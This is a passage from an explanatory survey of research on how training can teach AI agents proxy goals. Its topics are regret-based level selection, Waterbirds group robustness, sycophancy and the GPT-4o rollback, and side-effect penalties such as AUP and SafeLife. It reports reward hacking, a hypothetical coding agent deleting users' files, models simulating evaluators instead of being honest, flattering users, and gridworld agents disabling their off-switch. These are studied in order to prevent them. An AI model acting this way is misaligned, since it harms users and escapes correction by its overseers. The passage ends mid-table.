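Choosing the levels with the lowest scores did not work in Cheese in the Corner. The store filled up with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Regret-based methods quickly discard impossible mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better in them.

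### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate uses the agent's highest score so far in place of the best possible score, so it is too low unless the agent has done well in the level at least once, perhaps by luck. A lucky high score is unlikely in a counterexample, because it has only three chests. Suppose the best possible score is 2.8, the agent averages 1.5, and its highest score so far is 1.6. Its true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is 0.1. ACCEL can then replace the counterexample in its store with an ordinary level, where ten chests make a lucky run more likely. Because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it chooses, it can amplify the mistake.

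The same problem could hide a well-established harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes users' files every time it does a certain kind of task, and the grader correctly gives it 0.3 instead of 1. Its highest score so far on these tasks is also 0.3, so its estimated regret is zero, and the program would discard the tasks even though they are where the agent most needs practice.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to unlock a door. Few randomly generated mazes require the key, and agents trained by PLR with either of two standard estimates did extremely poorly when they needed it. The researchers replaced these estimates with one that compares the best prospects the agent's network predicted during an attempt with how the attempt continued. PLR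 then did much better.

The researchers also enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. At these sizes, random generation produced fewer useful levels and the replay methods fell behind. A trained generator that built each maze as the agent explored it did better, but took about four times as long to train.

Mead and colleagues measured skill rather than goals, but their estimate might also work well for finding counterexamples. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent predicted the most reward near the end wall, wherever the coin was. If it ran past the coin, its prediction would turn out far too high, and Mead and colleagues' estimate could flag the level. However, they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible ones. A counterexample in which the agent has ignored the coin every time would also get zero. They tested another rule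 that ranks levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and this would give that counterexample zero too. Neither rule can select a level for more practice unless the agent occasionally succeeds on it.

### Whether training can include the counterexamples

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can train on any level it might later face. This assumption matters most when the original training mix has no counterexamples (α = 0). In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese, separate it from the dish or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its store with counterexamples and prevented the failure even at α = 0, using either exact or estimated regret. The researchers did not have to specify the proxy, but they did have to allow edits that could create counterexamples.

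Counterexamples may not need to cover every case. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents on counterexamples with the cheese only within a small square around the corner, then tested them with the cheese anywhere. Regret-based methods sometimes prevented the failure, while domain randomization did poorly whatever the size of the square.

For language models, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes environments written as code as a practical option. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model reads a breakdown of its recent failures and chooses the settings for a program that generates its next training tasks. The model can change only those settings, so if the program always creates projects in which leftover files are safe to delete, no choice of settings will produce one in which they aren't.

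Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If an agent must choose between two identical doors, only one of which leads to a reward of 1, the lowest average regret it can guarantee, wherever the reward is placed, is 0.5. If training includes such levels, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.5 instead of zero, so a policy that needlessly loses 0.4 in some other level still counts as optimal. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out a related problem for training. Once the agent's regret is within this bound everywhere, the program that picks levels may offer only levels where the regret cannot fall further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' could restore the guarantee. Coding agents may often lack information in the same way, for example when they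 cannot tell whether a file has a backup.

### When the scorer overlooks the harm

Regret is only as reliable as the score used to compute it. Suppose a coding agent can finish a task faster by deleting a user's files, and the grader rewards speed but does not check the files. The table compares the grader's scores with scores that account for the lost files.

| What the agent does | Grader's score | Regret according to the grader | Score counting lost files | Regret counting lost files |
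|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the files | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Leaves the files alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the agent already deletes the files, the grader's scores show no regret, so PLR does not prioritize the task for replay. If the agent leaves them alone, its regret is 0.1, and PLR may replay the task until the agent learns to delete them. A rare scoring error might have little effect in ordinary training, but choosing levels by regret can make the agent encounter it often, as happens with rare counterexamples. Theorem 2 still holds, but it guarantees a high score from the grader, which the agent gets here by deleting the files. Someone inspecting the stored tasks might notice the error while the agent still leaves the files alone, but those tasks drop out of the store once it has learned to delete them.

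A trainer could respond by applying minimax regret to the scoring as well. Suppose the trainer does not know which of the two scoring rules in the table is right. Deleting the files then has a worst-case regret of 0.7 and leaving them alone only 0.1, so minimax regret favours leaving them alone. But this fails if none of the candidate rules counts the harm. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes related future work on minimizing worst-case regret when the trainer is unsure how closely the proxy reward correlates with the true one.

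*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn the proxy goal of simulating the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. Both goals earn the same reward on any level where the evaluator is right. On a level where the evaluator makes a mistake, the rewards differ, but they favor the agent that simulates the evaluator.

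## Bird photographs and flattering answers: counterexamples in training data

The maze agents mostly trained on new levels, so memorizing the solution to one maze helped little with the next. Many AI systems learn from a fixed collection of examples that they go through repeatedly. A network trained this way can memorize the few counterexamples and keep using the proxy everywhere else. Researchers have studied this closely in image classifiers, and a related problem arises in chatbots that learn to agree with their users.

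### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of pictures called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto forest, ocean or lake backgrounds. The network has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In training, about 95% of each type appear on the matching background, so the background is a good proxy for the bird. *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of each group:

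| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The counterexamples are the 240 mismatched pictures, which make up 5% of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

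Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network for 300 passes over the training pictures. By the end it classified every picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The low accuracy has little effect on the average because the average weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set.

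### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

**minimize over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ) and L₄(θ)**

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, and L₁ to L₄ are its average losses on the four groups of training pictures. The program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a picture and multiplies the weight of that picture's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. A group with persistently high losses therefore has more and more influence on training.

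This resembles minimax regret, but someone has to label the groups in advance, and the method uses loss instead of regret. A group of pictures too blurred for anyone to classify would get most of the weight, much as unsolvable mazes filled the store when Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by low score.

Group DRO worked well on Waterbirds only when something stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

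| How training ended | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Every training picture correct | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large network weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass through the pictures | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A network that gets every training picture right has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to correct. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where gender is a proxy for hair colour, ordinary training and group DRO tied at 41.1% under standard settings. A strong penalty on large weights forces the network to make some mistakes. Under ordinary training, these fall on the rare pictures, and the network classifies only 35.7% of the worst group correctly even in training, compared with 97.5% under group DRO.

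The model still did worse on new pictures from small groups than on the training pictures from those groups. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

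In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.0% for drawing pictures from all four groups equally often and 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO, down from 97.0% with ordinary training. The training set had the same 240 counterexamples each time, so group DRO eliminated about three-quarters of the worst group's errors by using them differently.

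The labels don't have to be exact, so someone who only roughly suspects what the proxy is can still benefit. In a CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### How a large network keeps the shortcut

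In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers of many sizes, giving all four groups equal total weight. On Waterbirds, the best classifier had only 90 adjustable features and misclassified 17.7% of the worst group in training and 26.6% in testing. Classifiers large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, that error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for the largest ones.

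Their explanation is that a large network can reach zero training error in several ways, and training tends to favour the one that requires the least memorization. If a network that looks only at the bird would get 10% of the pictures wrong because some birds are hard to make out, it would have to memorize about 480 pictures to fit the whole training set. A network that looks only at the background has to memorize just the 240 counterexamples, so training favours using the background. A small network cannot memorize so many pictures, and with equal group weights, ignoring the counterexamples would raise its training loss too much for it to rely on the background alone.

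In this rough calculation, the model learns to rely on the bird once counterexamples exceed 10% of the pictures, because relying on the background then leaves more exceptions to memorize. The threshold depends on how hard the intended rule is to apply, so we shouldn't expect it to be the same for every task. In the cheese mazes, it was about 1% in one game and 10% in two others. Simulations by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues fit this account. Larger models did worse on the exceptions only when exceptions were rare and the proxy was a clearer signal than the real feature. With equal numbers of ordinary examples and exceptions, larger models did better.

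They also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the proxy is a much clearer signal than the real feature, a sufficiently large classifier almost certainly gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong. A small one can keep that error below a quarter. In the proof, training favours the solution with the smaller sum of squared weights. This sum grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the proxy, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the real feature.

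Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that a proxy causes harm when combined with memorization, not on its own. They trained a network on artificial examples in which a proxy gave the right answer 90% of the time. When the examples had no individual details, the network first learned the proxy, then switched to the true feature to get the exceptions right. When they added random details to each example, the network used those details to memorize the exceptions and kept relying on the proxy.

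Their theorem is more pessimistic than the earlier one. If examples contain enough individual detail and the proxy is much easier to learn than the true feature, a linear classifier follows the proxy on new examples even if the proxy was right in only slightly more than 50.1% of training cases. These conditions are extreme, but they show that even a large share of counterexamples isn't guaranteed to stop a classifier from following the proxy.

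There is also direct evidence of memorization inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced correct answers on the exceptions to a small portion of a network's neurons. Interfering with those neurons sharply lowered accuracy on the exceptions in the training set but barely changed accuracy on the other pictures.

A coding agent could do the same if it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of projects. If deleting leftover files breaks the build in three of them, the agent can learn to recognize those three projects and keep deleting files in the rest.

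### Reweighting or discarding

A trainer can balance a data set by giving the exceptions more weight or by discarding ordinary examples. Adding weight may achieve nothing if the network can fit every example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues show that in their linear setting, the weights do not affect which solution training reaches, because an example with no loss contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

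Discarding examples does change the solution. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 pictures leaves 224, less than 5% of the original set. In the example above, a network that relies on the background would then have to memorize 112 pictures, while one that relies on the bird would have to memorize about 22. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full, weighted dataset.

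Later comparisons qualified this advice. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that both kinds of balancing could match specialized methods. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues balanced only the types of example, as a trainer who didn't know the proxy would have to do. On CelebA and a set of online comments, giving the rarer type more weight worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, probably because the network saw the same few exceptions too often.

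Discarding photographs by type failed on Waterbirds for a different reason. The dataset has 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so cutting the landbirds to match leaves only about 56 of the 184 photographs of landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues did better by discarding some photographs of the more common type and drawing the less common one more often. They also found that larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst group, provided the types were suitably balanced, so the 2020 result is not a general argument against large models.

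*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) adds a theoretical case for keeping the data. It considers retraining only a network's last layer, and finds that weighting the examples well works better than discarding some of them. Discarding leaves fewer examples for the same number of parameters, which makes overfitting worse, and the gap between the two methods widens as models grow.

### Training with no exceptions at all

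Most of these methods need at least a few counterexamples. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) repeated the Waterbirds test with all 240 counterexamples removed. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, and all but one of the other existing methods it compared also failed.

A trainer who knows the proxy can do without counterexamples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adapted models pretrained on images and text to represent a picture the same way whatever its background. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training picture had the matching background. In 2019, group DRO needed labelled exceptions to reach that accuracy. The newer method targets backgrounds specifically, so it would not help with a proxy that nobody had identified.

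### Why human ratings can favour flattery

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of truth. This side effect can accompany a good score because helpful answers often agree with the user, and people may also like agreement for its own sake.

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to score well with that model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined which qualities people favor in these comparisons. They described pairs of answers from an Anthropic data set using 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter model trained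 for the same task. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Newer measurements suggest that human preferences are a less central cause of flattering answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked three preference data sets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The data therefore put some pressure on models to agree with mistaken users, but the amount varies with the subject and how the raters worked.

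*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Much of the sycophancy arose before preference training, during pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often added little or nothing. For each model, the four most sycophantic data sets were all fine-tuning sets, and the fine-tuning sets also contained far more data than the preference sets. If the result holds for other models, repairing the preference data alone won't be enough, and developers will also need counterexamples in the earlier stages.

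### Making the truth independent of the user's opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind generated counterexamples automatically in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They used PaLM, a family of language models, and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned versions. The models' sycophancy had increased with size and with instruction tuning. On questions with no correct answer, for example, tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's view 26.0% more often.

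They built their training data as follows:

1. They took labelled examples from 17 public language data sets. One might label the sentence "this movie is great" as positive.
2. They turned each into a true or false claim, by stating that the sentence was or was not positive.
3. They added an invented user, with a random name, age and university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true.
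4. They asked whether the claim was right and trained the model to give the true answer.

If the invented users are right half the time, a model that copies their answers scores no better than guessing, and neither does one that always contradicts them. A sycophantic model wrongly treats the user's opinion as evidence, so it should learn to ignore that opinion rather than oppose it. Zero correlation between agreement and reward is therefore the right target here, although it was a weak one for serious harms such as deleting files.

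Before training, the researchers selected 100,000 examples and removed the opinions to test which claims each model could already classify correctly. They then dropped the claims that the model got wrong. The examples can teach a model that a claim's truth is independent of the opinion only if the model can already classify the claim. Otherwise, the correct answers agree and disagree with the opinion in no pattern the model can detect, and it may learn to answer at random.

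The researchers tested one model with 8 billion parameters, two with 62 billion and one with 540 billion. They mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes for the smallest model and six hours for the largest. On opinion questions with no correct answer, which the new data did not cover, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

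The results were more dramatic on 2,500 false sums such as "1 + 1 = 956446". All but the smallest model rejected almost all of them when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree with a sum when the user claimed to. After the extra training, the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the user said, although the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and always agreed with the false sums. It may not have known enough for the filtering to work, since it could have passed many of the checks by guessing.

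Filtering was essential for mid-sized models. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained on all the claims, but was almost perfect when the researchers removed every claim it had judged wrongly.

The false sums came in almost the same format as the training examples, with a self-introduction, a stated opinion and two answer options. The experiment is therefore better evidence of transfer to a new subject than of transfer to ordinary conversation, where users express their views less directly. Another reason for caution is that gains were smaller on opinion questions, even though these had a similar multiple-choice format.

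### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

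The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

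This can happen even when no single signal is new or extreme. Suppose flattery lowers the primary score by 0.2 and raises the user rating by 0.3. If the primary score is weighted 80% and the user rating 20%, flattery changes the total by −0.16 + 0.06 = −0.10, so training discourages it. With equal weights, the change is −0.10 + 0.15 = +0.05, so training encourages it. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

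OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting overly flattering answers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive evaluation and trial results.

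OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users try new models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to refine its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither statement includes results from a retrained model, so the episode is better evidence of how the problem arose than of how to fix it.

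### Variety, and the cost of memorizing

Training sets with the same number of counterexamples can give very different results. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 10% of the Waterbirds pictures, chosen in several ways. Four of the selections had exactly the same share of counterexamples.

| How they chose the pictures | Share of counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy |
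|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Difficult pictures, fixed group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% |
| At random, fixed group sizes | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Easy pictures, fixed group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| For varied visual content | 18.8% | 68.6% |

Raising the share of counterexamples helped when the pictures were chosen at random, but choosing difficult ones cancelled the gain. The best method identified recurring visual details and favoured pictures with details that the selection lacked but similar pictures shared. Similar pictures had to share the details because a rare picture can be an oddity. On another set of bird photographs, choosing only for rarity gave 33.1% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for the full method.

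*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) found that training on difficult pictures usually produced more robust classifiers than training on easy ones, but that this advantage could disappear when very few pictures were selected. A network with few examples probably needs clear ones before it can learn from borderline cases.

A hundred copies of one project in which deletion breaks the build would be a poor set of counterexamples for a coding agent, because the agent could memorize that project. Projects with different languages, folder layouts and reasons for keeping files would be harder to memorize, while the rule "leave other people's files alone" would cover all of them. The agent also has to be able to apply the rule. If nothing in a project indicates which files matter, the agent can only memorize the answer or guess, like Wei and colleagues'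 models when they could not correctly classify a claim as true or false.

A trainer can detect memorization by holding back some of the counterexamples. The Waterbirds network got every exception right in training, so its continued reliance on the shortcut showed up only on new pictures. Bayat and colleagues turned this check into a training method. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data, used each network's mistakes on the other half to identify likely exceptions, and focused the final network's training on those. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 66.4% to 88.1% without any group labels. Nobody therefore had to name the proxy, but the data still had to include pictures where the proxy failed.

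## Vases, SafeLife and text adventures: penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty changes the agent's score, whereas counterexamples change the situations in which it trains. A designer who knows which harm to expect can penalize it directly. Much of the research is more ambitious and seeks a general penalty for changing the world in ways the task doesn't need, so that designers don't have to list everything the agent might break.

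Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

**total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)**

The baseline is the state of the world that the penalty compares the current state to, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much that deviation reduces the reward. A penalty can allow a robot to break eggs for the large reward of making an omelette, while still deterring it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds. A flat ban on irreversible actions would be simpler, but the robot could then never make an omelette.

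There are three common baselines:

- the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start
- stepwise inaction, meaning the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action

### Measuring lost options

Both leading measures of deviation treat damage as a loss of options. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world:

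**d = (1/N) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)**

N is the number of possible states, and R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. If the shortest route from x to s takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1, so distant states count as less reachable. If γ is exactly 1 and the world has no chance events, R is 1 if the agent can ever reach s from x and 0 if it can't. The "max" means that only losses of reachability count.

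In a grid with two rows of three squares, an agent starts in the top left square and earns 10 points for getting to the top right, minus 1 point for each move. A vase stands in the top middle square and breaks if the agent steps there. The agent can be in any of the other five squares while the vase is whole and any of the six once it is broken, so there are 11 states. With γ = 1, an agent that has not touched the vase can still reach all 11. After breaking it, the agent can reach only the six states with a broken vase, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for this once, at the step when the vase breaks.

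| Route | Moves | Points after moves | Deviation | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Going through the vase saves two points, so the agent goes around it whenever λ is above 2 ÷ (5/11) = 4.4, even though the formula has no term specific to vases.

Counting every state is impractical outside toy worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. In the later, simpler form of the formula, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

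**task reward − λ × average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|**

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still expect to collect for goal i after taking action a. Suppose the grid has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point: finish with the vase whole, finish with it broken, and finish in the bottom left corner. All three are possible at the start. Breaking the vase rules out only the first, so the average change in Qᵢ is 1/3, and λ has to be above 6 to protect the vase.

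The auxiliary goals can be unrelated to vases or anything else the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random. In a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out, five random goals were enough to stop it from doing so. Their explanation is that an action that closes off one goal tends to close off many others, probably including what the designer actually wanted.

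AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which can prevent an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down can pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In Turner and colleagues' tests, agents using relative reachability or a losses-only version of AUP disabled the switch, while the agent using full AUP left it alone. An agent using a simpler version of AUP, which learned without a model of its environment, also disabled the switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people want.

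### Three bad incentives

A poorly designed penalty can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues identified three ways this happens and demonstrated each in a small gridworld.

The agent may interfere with changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a deviation, because the states that contain sushi are no longer reachable. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, whether they used relative reachability or attainable utility. Both inaction baselines avoid this, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

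The agent may also undo the benefits of its own task, which the researchers call offsetting. Here the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Most agents with this baseline rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put it back. It penalizes the rescue only once, when the agent earns the reward, because doing nothing after that leaves the vase safe.

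Finally, the penalty may not reflect the size of an effect. An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The penalty reaches its maximum after the first irreversible action, so the agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In the third gridworld, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushes, it can't exactly restore the original position, but one push leaves the box movable and the other traps it in a corner. Agents with the unreachability measure took the shorter route and trapped the box, whatever the baseline.

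| Bad incentive | Designs that produced it | Designs that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering | Starting state, with relative reachability or attainable utility | Either inaction baseline |
| Offsetting | Inaction since the start, in most versions | Starting state; stepwise inaction |
| Ignoring size | Unreachability, with any baseline | Relative reachability or attainable utility, with any baseline |

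Only the stepwise inaction baseline, combined with either of the two newer measures, avoided all three in every version. One version of relative reachability with γ = 1 also avoided all three with the ordinary inaction baseline, because that version does not penalize reversible actions such as lifting a vase.

These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work. For every design and gridworld, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that included the side effect. A designer who hasn't thought of the side effect couldn't choose the weight this way.

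Relative reachability is also less sensitive to the size of a side effect than it first appears. Suppose a room holds many vases, and a state records only which ones are broken. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, breaking two makes it three quarters, and breaking ten makes it 99.9%. The tenth vase therefore adds only 0.001 to the penalty, compared with 0.5 for the first, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to avoid breaking another. AUP with one auxiliary goal per vase would penalize each breakage equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could have the same effect.

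### A general penalty in a chaotic game

Gridworlds have dozens of states and usually one thing the agent can break. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Small disturbances can spread far, and the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

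In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. Agents earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas in three tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. The levels also contained green cells, which did not affect the task reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score. The agents never saw this score, and the AUP penalty did not refer to green cells.

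Since random goals over billions of states would be too hard to learn, the researchers produced a single auxiliary goal automatically:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. A small network then learned to compress each view of the game into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from different situations.
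3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The number had no particular meaning, but protecting the agent's ability to raise it also protected many of the green cells. The table compares AUP with the same training method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
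| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

It is surprising that a penalty could raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour early in training, since agents learned faster once the penalty began. A perfectly trained agent could not gain task reward this way, so the result doesn't show that agents can generally avoid side effects without losing task reward.

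The researchers also tried a cruder penalty, the number of cells that differed from the start of the level. On the three tasks where little changed by itself, this penalty kept side effects low, and on two of them lower than AUP did, but the agent always earned less reward than with AUP. On the task with spreading yellow cells, the agent usually earned no reward and moved erratically, probably because the starting-state baseline penalizes it for yellow cells that appear whatever it does.

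The experiment provides limited evidence about new situations. In the main comparison, each agent was tested on the same eight levels it trained on. When the researchers used more levels, side effects tended to increase, although AUP still caused fewer than unpenalized training. Results also depended on which levels the agent got. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the standard settings kept 98% of the reward but left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the first comparison.

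Raising the final penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made agents more cautious, and at 1 and 5 they stopped moving altogether. Raising λ gradually helped, because a heavy penalty early in training can make the agent settle for doing nothing before it has learned a careful way to do the task. Agents did well with one auxiliary goal and poorly with four or eight, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

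### Penalizing harms by name

Some harms leave an agent's options intact. A lie may not stop the agent from doing anything else, so AUP might penalize it only slightly. Designers who know which harm they want to prevent can train a classifier to recognize it and penalize the agent directly.

Pan and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures in which the player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for deception, theft, killing and other harms. The games often reward harmful choices, so harm can be a way to earn the reward, not only a side effect.

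Pan and colleagues' agent estimates the value of each available action and learns from the points it earns. They added what they called an artificial conscience, a language model that scores each action for harm. During training, the agent uses an adjusted value:

**adjusted value = estimated value − λ, if the harm score is above a threshold**

The value is reduced only for harm above a threshold. The deduction can differ between broad types of harm, but within a type it is the same for anything above the threshold. A petty theft and a ruinous one may therefore lead to the same deduction, so the incentive to ignore the size of an effect can return.

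Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents with and without this penalty on ten of the games. They also tried steering the unpenalized agents at test time, without any retraining. A separate classifier rates each action for one kind of harm, and the program mixes its preferences with the agent's:

**chance of an action = (1 − w) × agent's probability + w × classifier's probability**

The agent plays as it was trained when w = 0, and the classifier alone determines its actions when w = 1. The table gives points as a percentage of those available and scales the violation count so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100.

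| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
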